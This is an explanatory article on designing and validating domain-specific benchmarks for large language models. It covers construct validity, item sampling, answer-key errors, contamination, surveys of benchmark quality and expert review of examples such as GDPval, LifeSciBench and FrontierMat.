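# How domain-specific benchmarks for large language models are designed and validated

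## What a domain benchmark contains and what it claims

A domain-specific benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for measuring how well large language models (LLMs) handle one specialised field. Researchers have built such benchmarks for medicine, law, materials science, nuclear engineering and many other subjects. Developers use the scores to report progress, and organisations use them to choose a model. Both usually want to conclude from a high score that a model is good at the field, but the score alone shows only how well it did on the questions or tasks in the benchmark.

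### Items, answer keys, labels and scores

An item is one question or task, together with what a marker needs to score it. For most items, this is an answer key, the answer recorded as correct. Items that could have many right answers instead have a scoring rubric, which describes what earns full, partial or no credit. *NuclearQAv2* (2026), a benchmark for nuclear engineering, has yes/no items, numeric items, and "verbal" items that call for a short answer in words. A yes/no answer must match the key, a numeric answer must fall within a tolerance, and verbal items need some way of accepting synonyms and paraphrases.

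Makers also label their items. A competence label names the knowledge or skill an item requires, and a difficulty level classes it as, for example, easy, medium or hard. Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*, used a language model to write 1,078 middle school and 1,150 high school items based on American science standards. Each item has one label for its area of science and another for the kind of thinking involved: recall, conceptual understanding or applied reasoning. A second language model marked answers to recall items right or wrong and gave the other answers 0, 0.5 or 1, so a difference between recall and applied scores partly reflects the different marking rules.

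The score is usually an average. If a model earns a mark sᵢ between 0 and 1 on each of n items, its score is (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)/n. Averaging involves a choice of weights. Schroeder and colleagues report one average that weights every question equally and another that weights every area of science equally. Weakness in an area with few questions lowers the second average more than the first.

As an example, an invented benchmark has 200 questions on electrical grid protection, meaning the equipment and settings that disconnect a faulty line before the damage spreads. Its makers label 100 questions easy, 60 medium and 40 hard. A frontier model, A, and a cheaper model, B, answer all 200, and each question is worth half a percentage point. If E, M and H are the percentages a model gets right at the three levels, its overall score is 0.5E + 0.3M + 0.2H. These weights depend only on how many questions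 the makers happened to write at each level, not on anything about grid protection.

### Three claims about the items, and a conclusion about models

Makers of domain benchmarks typically claim that their items are representative of the task domain (the full range of questions or work they stand for) in content and proportion. They also claim that each item requires the competence it is labeled as testing, and that items labeled hard demand more of the field's expertise than those labeled easy.

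From these claims they draw a conclusion about model tiers, which are groups of models set apart by capability, price, size or access. Suppose A and B did about equally well on the easy grid questions and A did much better on the hard ones. The natural conclusion, that frontier models can do advanced grid-protection work that cheaper models cannot, depends on all three claims. If the hard questions are hard mainly because they are long or ambiguously worded, the gap reflects how well the models read such questions. If the hard questions all come from one part of the subject, the gap reflects performance on that part.

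### The chain of inference and where it breaks

Educational testing has dealt with this problem for decades. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats validation as an argument in which the researcher states each inference leading from the responses to the final conclusion, along with its assumptions, and then looks for evidence on them. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for medical educators, list Kane's four inferences as scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision, and advise testing the most questionable assumptions first. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply this approach to machine learning. They use Kane's bridge analogy to explain that one failed inference can undermine the conclusion even if the others hold.

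The first step in a domain benchmark is from the task domain to the items. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark's items as, in effect, a sample from a much larger set of possible items. That sample can be skewed for mundane reasons. The paper gives the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so success on those questions would not predict success with larger numbers, where LLMs struggle. The grid benchmark could have a similar problem if textbooks supplied many questions about relay settings and almost none about working out, from incomplete records, why a line tripped. The mix of item types can also be unrepresentative. Schroeder and colleagues aimed for a roughly equal split between recall, conceptual and applied items, which is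 a reasonable design decision but not evidence that school science has those proportions.

The next step, from items to score, relies on an answer key that may be wrong or too narrow. ImageNet, an influential photograph-labelling benchmark in computer vision, records one correct label per picture, although by one estimate about 20% of the pictures have several plausible labels. The organisers compensated by allowing a model five guesses and counting it right if any of them matched. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a model can then get full marks by naming the right breed of dog and adding four absurd guesses, while another that gives five sensible labels for a dog in a street gets no marks if none matches the recorded one.

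A score on these items then has to stand for the score the model would get on other items of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three sufficient conditions:

- the model is independent of the items, which fails if the questions and answers were in its training data;
- the items are independent draws from a single population;
- there are enough of them.

The last condition can be quantified. If the 200 grid questions were a random sample, the standard error of a score (roughly, how far it typically falls from the model's long-run average on such questions) would be at most √(0.25/200), or 3.5 percentage points. For the 40 hard questions alone, it could reach 7.9 points. The conclusion about tiers therefore depends most on the least precise scores.

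The biggest step is inferring an ability from a score, and perhaps then deciding which model to use. ImageNet gives some idea of which conclusions hold up. When researchers rebuilt it using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. Other image datasets show the same pattern of large drops and stable rankings. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore defend the inference for rankings and are cautious about absolute scores. Stable rankings help show which of two models is better, but they help less with sorting models into tiers, because a claim that one group of models has a capability and another lacks it depends on the size of the gap as well as its direction.

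### Construct validity

The ability a benchmark is meant to measure is a construct, something nobody can observe directly. The phrase "construct validity" comes from an American Psychological Association committee that worked on standards for tests between 1950 and 1954. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), defined a construct in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* as a "postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". They imagined a test X whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety has rivals, such as the claim that it measures academic ambition. Researchers can test these explanations by finding where they predict different results. In the invented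 data, X is almost unrelated to social class or career aims, which counts against ambition.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the construct it is said to measure. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, made it the centre of all test validation in a 1989 handbook chapter. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) restates his view that validity belongs to the meaning someone gives a score, and to the actions based on it, rather than to the test itself. On this view, it makes little sense to call a benchmark "validated" without saying for what. Messick names two main threats to validity. A test may leave out important parts of the construct (construct underrepresentation), or its scores may vary for reasons unrelated to the construct (construct-irrelevant variance). Irrelevant factors can lower scores, as when a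 test of subject knowledge demands too much reading, or raise them, as when the format gives clues or some test-takers already know the material. An LLM that saw the answers in training is an extreme case of such a test-taker.

Four kinds of evidence matter most for benchmarks. Content evidence shows that the items are relevant to the task domain and cover it in suitable proportions. Convergent evidence shows that scores agree with independent measures of the same ability. Discriminant evidence shows that scores do not agree too closely with measures of different abilities. Predictive evidence shows that scores predict a later outcome that people care about, such as the quality of work on the job.

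Discriminant evidence is the easiest to overlook. The classic warning in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) is a 1930s test of "social intelligence". Three parts of that test correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, and mostly correlated more strongly with parts of a test of general mental alertness, so there was little sign that it measured anything separate. Campbell and Fiske also argued that every test mixes the trait of interest with the method used to measure it, and that separating the two requires measuring several traits by several methods.

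This applies to *NuclearQAv2*, whose yes/no items are meant to assess factual grounding and whose numeric items are meant to assess multi-step calculation. Models do better on the yes/no items, but blind guessing also gets about half of a balanced set of yes/no questions right and almost no numeric ones. Since each competence is tested in a different answer format, the scores cannot show how much of the difference comes from models knowing facts better than they calculate and how much comes from the format.

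Researchers disagree somewhat about how much theory a benchmark needs. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that Messick and Kane's approach covers inferences from scores at length but gives little attention to what the construct is. He prefers Cronbach and Meehl's original programme, which defines an ability by a network of predicted relations to other abilities. He is writing about broad capabilities such as reasoning, but his criticism seems fair for specialised fields too, because a construct such as "competence in grid protection" is only as definite as the account the benchmark's makers give of it.

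### Performance and competence

Performance is what a model does on particular items on a particular occasion. Competence is the underlying capacity, which should be evident across all the problems that call for it. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in 1965, separating knowledge of a language from its use. Jiang and Zhai (2026) apply it to testing in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They argue that because a claim of competence covers every problem governed by the same rule, a finite test can reveal failures but cannot prove that a model is competent.

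Their experiment uses about the simplest rule available. The model reads a shuffled list of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and says whether the person at one end of the line is in front of the person at the other. Each puzzle has two equivalent wordings, the second of which swaps the names and the direction in some statements ("Bob is behind Amy"). With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, was right on 77.5% of the puzzles in their original wording. It got both wordings right in only 56.8% of the pairs for which it gave usable answers. Unlike in the ImageNet studies, the models' ranking also changed, depending on the vocabulary. Over all lengths, GPT-4.1 scored 93.1% and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B scored 81.4% when the puzzles used "front" and "behind", but GPT-4.1 scored 70.9% and Qwen3.5-27B scored 86.2% when they used "left" and "right".

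A newer model, GPT-5.4, did much better. Set to reason at length before answering, it scored above 99% on both wordings for lines of up to 1,024 people. At 2,048 people, it scored 94.0% on the original wording and 65.0% on the other, though those longer puzzles also presented the statements differently. The weakness was much smaller but still present, and a test that stopped at 1,024 people would not have shown it.

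Low scores can also be misread. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that failing a test does not prove that a model lacks a capacity. A model that has not been trained to follow instructions may be unable to answer in the required format and still assign a higher probability to the correct completion than to the wrong one. On a domain benchmark, a low score may likewise come from a strict output format or a short limit on answer length.

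*Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that benchmark performance is highly unsuitable as a measure of competence that generalises across tasks. Schroeder and colleagues claim only that their scores reflect observed performance rather than underlying competence. This claim is safe, but it leaves out much of what users need to know. A school choosing a model cares about the questions its pupils will ask, and hardly any of those will be among the benchmark's 2,228. Users therefore have to make some inference beyond the benchmark's items, and the practical question is what evidence supports it.

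Validating a benchmark requires more than one kind of evidence. A panel of engineers can judge whether the grid questions cover the subject, but their opinion does not establish which questions are hard for models. Correlations between scores may show that questions under two competence labels test the same ability, but would not show that half the field was missing from the benchmark.

| Kind of evidence | What it can test |
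|---|---|
| Surveys of published benchmarks | How often makers support any of the three claims |
| Expert judgement of the questions | Representative items |
| Annotation studies, in which people or models label items independently | Competence labels |
| Item response theory, which estimates item difficulty and model ability together from the pattern of right and wrong answers | Difficulty levels, as models experience them |
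| Human ratings and human performance | Difficulty levels, as people experience them |
| Patterns of correlation between scores | Whether competence labels separate different abilities |
| Controlled changes to wording, answer options and scoring rules | Whether labels and levels reflect the field or the format |
| Comparisons of model tiers with other features held fixed | The conclusion that a score gap is a capability gap |
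| Field studies and trials | Whether scores predict results in use |

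## Surveys of published benchmarks: how often the claims are supported

Bean and colleagues read a large number of papers on language-model benchmarks in general and counted how many offered support for their claims. Other teams have done the same for single fields such as medicine and programming. These surveys all found that support is often thin, but their figures for exactly how often are much less reliable.

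### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of the conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search of titles and abstracts left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then rejected 77 more, leaving 445. In a test on 50 articles, the automated step wrongly excluded one of the nine relevant ones, so the review probably missed some benchmarks, but not most.

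One reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about each paper, covering what the benchmark measures, its tasks, its scoring and its claims. A second reviewer independently answered the same questions for a random sample of 46 papers. The team measured agreement with the Brennan–Prediger kappa, κ = (p − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k), where p is the proportion of papers on which the two reviewers agree and k is the number of possible answers. A kappa of 0 is the value expected from random guessing, and 1 is perfect agreement.

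Mean agreement between reviewers over 30 questions was moderate (0.524), but it varied widely by question. Reviewers nearly always agreed on whether a benchmark was publicly available (0.939). They agreed only 53.7% of the time on whether a paper defines what it measures. Chance agreement is 50% with two possible answers, so κ = (0.537 − 0.5)/0.5, or about 0.07.

| What reviewers recorded | Share of benchmarks | Agreement (κ) |
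|---|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% | 0.07 |
| Definition is contested | 47.8% of those with a definition | 0.32 |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% | 0.15 |
| Uses random sampling, at least in part | 17.1% | 0.12 |
| Offers evidence of its own validity | 53.4% | 0.31 |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% | 0.61 |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | not given |

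Several of the figures that matter most for validity are therefore rough. The share of contested definitions is also reported inconsistently, so it can only be given as about half. The paper's text puts it at 47.8%, but its codebook counts 225 contested definitions and 203 widely agreed ones, which would be slightly more than half.

The finding on real-world tasks depends on how reviewers defined "real-world". They counted writing a working database query from a plain-language request as a complete real-world task, shopping on a mock website as partly real, and answering exam-style science questions as only representative. They put 36.9% of benchmarks at least partly in the representative category, where many domain benchmarks would fall.

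The standard for counting a benchmark among the 53.4% that offer evidence of validity was low. For example, a benchmark qualified if its makers suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Evidence from outside the benchmark is much rarer. The paper reports that 31.2% of benchmarks include a comparison with a more realistic setting, but the codebook shows that most of these (119) are benchmarks that reviewers judged to be realistic themselves. Only 23, about 5% of the total, compared their results with those from a more realistic setting.

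Few papers report uncertainty, so readers usually cannot tell whether a gap between model tiers on a small set of hard questions is larger than chance would produce.

### Four ways to choose the items

Bean and colleagues sort benchmarks by how their makers selected items from all the possible ones. Their calculator-free mathematics exam, an American high-school competition called the AIME, can illustrate the methods. Suppose a researcher wants to know how well models solve competition-style problems in general, whatever the numbers. Each method of sampling would give a different benchmark:

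- Convenience sampling takes whatever is at hand, such as past AIME papers, with their easy arithmetic.
- Targeted sampling starts with a map of the task domain, perhaps topics crossed with sizes of number, and selects or writes problems for each part of it.
- Criterion sampling keeps every item that passes a stated rule, such as all problems in a large archive that involve a number over 10,000.
- Random sampling defines the domain and draws from it by chance.

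Random sampling is the only one of these sampling methods that directly justifies the usual formula for a score's standard error, but it is the least common of the three more deliberate ones. The share of benchmarks that used each method at least in part was 55.2% for targeted sampling, 46.2% for criterion sampling and 17.1% for random sampling.

The paper is inconsistent about convenience sampling. In its results section, 12.3% of benchmarks used it exclusively and "another 27.0%" used it in part, for a total of 39.3%, but its recommendations give the total as 27.0%. The other percentages fit the larger figure slightly better. Benchmarks that used a single method add up to 47.6%, so the remaining 52.4% should have combined at least two. Those benchmarks average 2.1 methods each if the total for convenience sampling is 39.3%, but 1.9 if it is 27.0%. The lower average is possible only if reviewers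 assigned no method to some papers. Neither figure deserves much weight, since agreement on this question was only 0.12.

A convenience sample can still be representative, since an exam board may have carefully matched its questions to the field, and a targeted sample can be unrepresentative if it relies on a poor description of the field. The count shows how often makers tried to ensure representativeness themselves, not how often they achieved it.

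### Audits of single fields

The main review provides limited evidence about specialized fields. Its codebook classes 321 benchmarks as testing a general capability and 118 as testing a specific application. It also leaves out specialist journals and benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Audits of single fields fill some of this gap. An early model for them was BetterBench, in which Reuel and colleagues (2024) scored and ranked 24 AI benchmarks from various fields against 46 criteria, covering each benchmark from design to retirement.

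In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) scored 56 medical benchmarks on 46 criteria they had developed. A language model generated the initial scores, and three language-processing researchers with experience in clinical informatics corrected them. They judged 66% of the benchmarks insufficiently diverse or representative, and found that 88% did nothing about contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. They found a compelling analysis of whether the content covers the field in 54% of the benchmarks.

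Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, reached a very different result on representativeness when they rated 39 medical benchmarks with a standard tool for appraising studies. They rated 27 benchmarks "yes", 12 "cannot tell" and none "no".

The two teams probably disagree mainly because they have different ideas of what a benchmark should represent, though they also reviewed different sets of benchmarks. Gong and colleagues gave a "yes" to MedQA and MedMCQA, two large collections of medical exam questions. Chen and colleagues cite the same two as examples of convenient sources that benchmark makers prefer to data from complex clinical work. Exam questions may represent medical exams well but medical practice badly, so the rating depends on which the rater has in mind. Gong and colleagues themselves conclude that exam scores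 are a misleading guide to clinical readiness.

Data from practice could settle whether benchmarks' claims are supported in a way that reading more papers would not. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) describes small experiments that compared popular medical benchmarks with real clinical data and found significant gaps in validity.

The largest audit, *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2025), covers 672 programming benchmarks from 2014 to 2025, though parts of the paper give the total as 572. About 46% had no quality check on their data, 79.8% did not address contamination, and only a third of the evaluations included repeated runs. Many of these benchmarks score a program by running tests on it, yet 82.5% ignored coverage, or how much of the program the tests execute.

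Here the annotators agreed far more often than the reviewers in the general survey, with kappas of 0.76 to 0.92 (on a slightly different version of the statistic), probably because their task was easier. They looked for words such as "leakage" or "cutoff date" and marked a practice as "present" if the paper mentioned it and "not mentioned" otherwise. This method is reliable, but a team that removed duplicates without writing about it counts as not having done so, and a cursory manual check counts the same as a thorough one. Asking whether a task is realistic or a sample is representative gets closer to validity, but readers disagree on the answers.

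Some of the missing practices were probably never carried out. Cao and colleagues also surveyed 49 researchers, about half of whom had built a code benchmark, and more than 15% did not know that the data should match the scope of what the benchmark tests. From 2024 to 2025, the number of new benchmarks with some manual checking rose from 84 to 193, but the number built without considering coverage also rose, from 77 to 123.

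Recent papers on legal benchmarks do more to describe and critique them than to count how often their claims are supported. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026) catalogues legal benchmarks by source, size and metric. One of them, LAiW, takes its 11,605 questions from existing Chinese datasets. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* raises a problem that such a catalogue could easily miss. Legal benchmarks typically give the model facts an expert has already sorted, whereas people without a lawyer tend to bury or omit the important ones. The paper therefore treats benchmark scores as an upper limit on how well models would serve those people.

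### Running the benchmarks instead of reading about them

All these surveys count what benchmark makers wrote in their papers. A paper can follow every recommended practice and still describe a benchmark that gives misleading scores, so checking the scores requires running the benchmark. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions.

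Their most striking case is RedSage-Bench, whose settings cut off a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6, an Alibaba model, writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it was cut off before answering. Letting it finish raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. Effects this large were unusual. For example, changing how answers were extracted from the output moved one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median effect among the affected models was 1.3 points.

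The audit also found differences between the benchmarks as described and as released. The SecBench paper reports 47,910 questions, but its makers released only 3,000, of which 661 are in English. When four language models sorted a sample of the benchmarks' questions into recall and analysis, they classified more than 95% of those from four benchmarks as recall and more than 95% of those from a fifth as analysis. A total score on any of these five is therefore weak evidence of how well a model does the other kind of work.

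Some answer keys were also wrong. Berriche and colleagues flagged 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the key. An automated checker with web search examined 998 of them and confirmed 238 errors. Because the team checked only flagged questions, these figures don't give an overall error rate for the benchmarks.

Hands-on audits can also contain errors. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, found several faults in their own audit software that would have changed their main findings, including one they introduced while fixing another.

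### Checklists and official guidance

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist with eight recommendations. Makers should:

1. define what they are measuring, including what they leave out;
2. keep unrelated skills, such as producing a strict output format, from affecting the score;
3. choose items that represent the task domain;
4. explain the limits of any data they reuse;
5. test for contamination and keep some items private;
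6. use statistics to compare models;
7. analyze the errors that models make;
8. justify the benchmark's validity.

The team does not expect every benchmark to satisfy every checklist item. It suggests publishing the completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for each item skipped.

They try it out on GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math problems. They rate GSM8K well for its clear definition, newly written questions and repeated runs, and less well for having no error analysis and no private items. Other researchers wrote a new set of similar questions and found that models did substantially worse on them, which suggests contamination. Even a careful reading of the original GSM8K paper could not have revealed this. They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of grade-school math but more doubtful as a measure of "logical reasoning".

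Official guidance is at an earlier stage. On January 30, 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, released draft voluntary guidelines, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses the individual practices. Evaluators should define their objective first and then select benchmarks that meet it. Their analysis should allow for chance variation in how a model answers the same question on different runs and in which questions were sampled. NIST covers the statistics in more detail in a separate report, AI 800-3. When evaluators publish, they should qualify their claims and consider giving results for individual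 items as well as averages.

The Princeton researchers support this structure but think reliability gets too little attention in the draft. Two models with the same accuracy can differ in an important way if one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails unpredictably. The draft presents repeated trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and the researchers want them to be a basic requirement.

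The comment period for the draft of NIST AI 800-2 closed on March 31, 2026, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 for evaluations of AI agents. The NAAIMES document explicitly leaves out how to build an evaluation and how to interpret the results, the two stages where a domain benchmark's claims most need support.

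## Expert judgement on whether the questions represent the field

Benchmark makers usually rely on experts to support the claim that their questions represent the field. Experts help choose the sources for the questions and later check the questions, nearly always one at a time. The choice of sources largely determines which parts of the field a benchmark can cover, and checking individual questions does little to correct any gaps.

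### Exams, teaching cases and textbooks

A professional exam is a convenient source of benchmark questions because an exam board has already written a syllabus and decided how much each topic should count. A team that reuses the questions inherits those decisions and doesn't need to consult experts about coverage again. The benchmark EDU 1.0 takes its items from exams. So does MaScQA, which has 650 materials science problems from a graduate entrance exam, according to *FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

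Exams tend to leave out work that examiners cannot mark quickly and uniformly, which is one reason medical exam scores are a poor guide to clinical practice. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) uses case studies from business school teaching instead of exam questions.

BusinessCaseBench has 615 questions from 238 cases in 18 disciplines. One question asks for a valuation of a luxury carmaker when it first sells shares to the public. Another asks whether a hospital should promote an excellent clinician who clashes with its collaborative culture. The expert judgement comes from the instructors' written solutions, which a language model turns into scoring rubrics. Three annotators also wrote rubrics and marked answers for a subset of questions, but only to check the grading, not the choice of questions. Cases are closer to professional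 work than exams are, but a case writer has already gathered the facts and framed the decision, both of which a manager often has to do.

Textbooks, the source for *NuclearQAv2*, already divide a subject into topics that a benchmark can cover. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach furthest with FLAME, a system in which language models write questions from textbook chapters. An expert in the field picks the books and the relevant sections, then checks a list of competencies that follows the chapter headings, which takes only a few hours. FLAME's machine learning benchmark uses three books, and its corporate finance and personal finance benchmarks use one each.

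Experts made two other checks on the finished questions. They solved random samples, finding wrong answer keys for 3 of 100 machine learning problems and none of 102 finance problems, and they judged every problem relevant to its chapter. Neither check tested whether the chapters cover the field. If the one corporate finance textbook neglects a topic, the benchmark does too, and experts comparing questions with chapters would have had no reason to notice. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that such benchmarks inherit the perspectives and possible biases of their sources.

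### Current research: FrontierMat

Textbooks mostly contain settled knowledge, so Chen, Huang and colleagues built FrontierMat from recent experiments in materials science. Each of its 330 multiple-choice problems describes a real study, and the model must either infer a withheld result or draw a conclusion from the evidence. One problem concerns a composite of carbon fibre and plastic, in which a stronger bond between the two does not necessarily make the whole material stronger.

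Some problems came from journal articles. The team retrieved 25,182 articles published from 2022 to 2026 and screened the titles and abstracts for experimental studies in four areas of application: aerospace, semiconductors, robotics and nuclear fusion. The team then read the remaining 4,000 articles in full and kept the 2,186 that reported a specific experimental result with enough context to build a problem on.

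The rest came from 13 research groups, nine of them academic and four from industry or national laboratories. The groups contributed problems from their latest work, some of it unpublished. They also suggested research directions for the literature-based problems, which led the team to include some older studies, the earliest from 1998.

Searching 25,000 articles does not make the final problems a representative sample. The screening favoured studies with a clear measured outcome. Even if every problem came from a different article, the 330 problems would use only about 15% of the 2,186 sources, and the paper does not describe choosing them at random. The partner groups' interests helped to shape the selection. These groups work on structural composites, ceramic components, polymers and coatings, semiconductor defects, low-dimensional materials and electrocatalysts. Groups that study steel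 or cement might have led the team to choose different problems.

Practitioners then reviewed all 330 problems, each in their own field. They saw the correct answer, where the result appeared in the source, and an explanation of every option. They marked each problem "approve", "revise" or "reject" after considering three questions:

- Does the problem pose a question that their own research or development work faces?
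- Is the withheld outcome the kind of result their work turns on?
- Are the wrong options mistakes that a competent colleague could make?

Chen, Huang and colleagues revised or removed any problem that failed review. The review was demanding, which gives good reason to think that the problems matter to people in the field. But the finished set is still an uneven sample of frontier materials research, as the team acknowledges. About 40% of the problems concern mechanical properties, composites are over-represented, and only 24 problems depend on structure at the intermediate scale of grains, fibres and pores. The team reports results separately by domain and scale.

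### Asking practitioners what they do: LifeSciBench

Published studies also contain little about the daily work around an experiment, such as troubleshooting or planning, but researchers can learn about it directly through a survey. For LifeSciBench, which OpenAI released in June 2026, Liu, Ho and colleagues asked practising life scientists which workflows they use most often in applied research. They grouped the answers into seven categories: handling evidence, analysis, design and optimization, scientific reasoning, validation and operations, translation to the clinic, and communication.

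Then 173 scientists wrote 750 tasks, each with its own rubric. All the scientists had a doctorate and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. In one task, the model receives gene-activity data from a slide of cervical cancer tissue. It must sort the spots on the slide into four clusters, name the main cell type in each, and recommend one or two targeted therapies for the patient.

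OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* says that the scientists behind the tasks have direct experience of advancing drug discovery programmes. The benchmark's seven subject areas reflect this background. They cover mainly the life sciences used in developing drugs, including genomics, medicinal chemistry and clinical science, and have no category for ecology or plant science.

LifeSciBench has an unusually large independent review. The 453 reviewers had written none of the tasks, and 97% of them held a doctorate. They said how far they agreed that each task had four qualities:

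| Quality | Strongly agreed | Agreed overall |
|---|---|---|
| Reflects realistic life science work | 86.8% | 98.3% |
| Tests the appropriate reasoning and expertise | 86.4% | 98.1% |
| Has a sound basis in evidence or expert consensus | 77.1% | 96.5% |
| Is a strong item for evaluating models | 79.1% | 96.6% |

The ratings are strong evidence that the tasks are relevant, although high approval was likely because the tasks had already been through at least two rounds of expert review. A comparison, such as the same reviewers' ratings of tasks from an older benchmark, would make the ratings more informative. The evidence on the mix of tasks is much weaker. The survey produced the seven categories, but the paper does not report how often scientists named each workflow, so readers cannot compare the benchmark's proportions with the survey's.

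Some benchmarks built from practitioners' own work also select for difficulty, which changes what the items represent. *Xpertbench* (2026), from ByteDance's research team Seed, has 1,346 tasks in fields such as finance, law and education. Its selection panel looked for typical, frequent tasks that are also substantially difficult for leading models. If models already handle the most common tasks well, the difficulty requirement excludes those tasks, even though they are typical of the field.

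### Occupational statistics: GDPval and Agents' Last Exam

Government statistics offer a way to choose items without relying so much on the experts a team happens to recruit. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark, used them to decide which jobs to cover. Their procedure had three steps:

1. They selected the sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US gross domestic product in the second quarter of 2024. There were nine.
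2. They identified "predominantly digital" occupations using O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what workers in each occupation do. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classified each listed task as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its total, after weighting each task by its relevance, importance and frequency.
3. Within each sector, they took the five qualifying occupations with the highest total wages. The final list has 44 occupations, one short of the 45 that this rule implies.

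Workers in the 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, with at least five professionals for each occupation. Each occupation has 30 tasks, 1,320 in total, and OpenAI published five from each as a "gold" subset of 220. Each task received at least three human reviews. One reviewer from the same occupation judged whether the task was representative of the job and whether a colleague could complete it with the information given.

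The economic filter is transparent, but it leaves out sectors below 5% of the economy, as well as physical jobs. Even within the chosen occupations, the benchmark excludes tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. Patwardhan and colleagues described the benchmark in their original abstract as covering "real-world economically valuable tasks", then narrowed this to "digital knowledge-work tasks" in a later version.

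GDPval also gives the model most of the context it needs, whereas professionals often have to work out what a client or manager wants. To test how much this matters, the team cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, so its normal GDPval score probably overstates how well it would do if it had to find the context itself.

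Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) cover more kinds of work in *Agents' Last Exam*. They also started from O*NET and the US government's occupational classification. They grouped occupations with similar software-based work into 55 subdomains and dropped sectors whose core work is not digital. Committees of experts mapped the workflows in each domain, and practitioners submitted projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. In the final review, an expert committee checked that the reference output was correct, the scoring limits were reasonable, and the task supplied enough context.

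All 55 subdomains have some tasks, although 323 of the 1,490 tasks were still awaiting final review when the paper appeared. The benchmark mainly omits work whose quality a program cannot check. The submission rules exclude "Design an RPG game with monsters" because it has no objective target, but they allow a request to reproduce an existing game because software can compare the copy with the original. The benchmark can therefore include game development but leave out much of what game designers do.

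### Why approving every item is not enough

A reviewer who sees one task at a time can judge whether it belongs in the field but not what is missing from the set. If OpenAI had filled LifeSciBench with 750 variations on the cervical cancer task, reviewers might have rated every one of them realistic, well grounded and useful. The approval figures would look about the same, but the benchmark would cover only a small part of one field.

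Experts rated the tasks in GDPval's public subset 4.50 out of 5 for representativeness on average, with a median of 5. Yet those tasks involve only 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks in the paper's reference list, or about 14%. The two figures are compatible because the experts rated whether each task was typical of the job, not whether the tasks together covered it.

Experts can also judge a question set as a whole. For *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) showed investment bankers two benchmarks of professional work, GDPval and APEX-Agents. The bankers found some tasks oversimplified and some rubrics too incomplete to catch unusable work, and said that the benchmarks left out essential parts of a junior banker's job. The criticism is partly unfair to GDPval, because the researchers were building a competing benchmark and GDPval does not list investment banking among its occupations.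 Still, reviewing the questions one by one would probably not have revealed that parts of the job were missing.

The mix of items can change the score considerably, even if reviewers approve every item. On LifeSciBench, OpenAI's specialised model GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks but 28.1% of those that came with files or web links. About 53% of the tasks require files, and the model's overall pass rate was 36.1%. At the same two pass rates, it would score 31.5% overall if 80% of the tasks came with such material (0.2 × 45.1 + 0.8 × 28.1), and 41.7% if 20% did.

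### Measuring coverage

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of categories in some list that have at least one item. The result depends heavily on the list, as GDPval shows:

| List of categories | Covered by GDPval | Share |
|---|---|---|
| O*NET skills | 25 of 35 | 71% |
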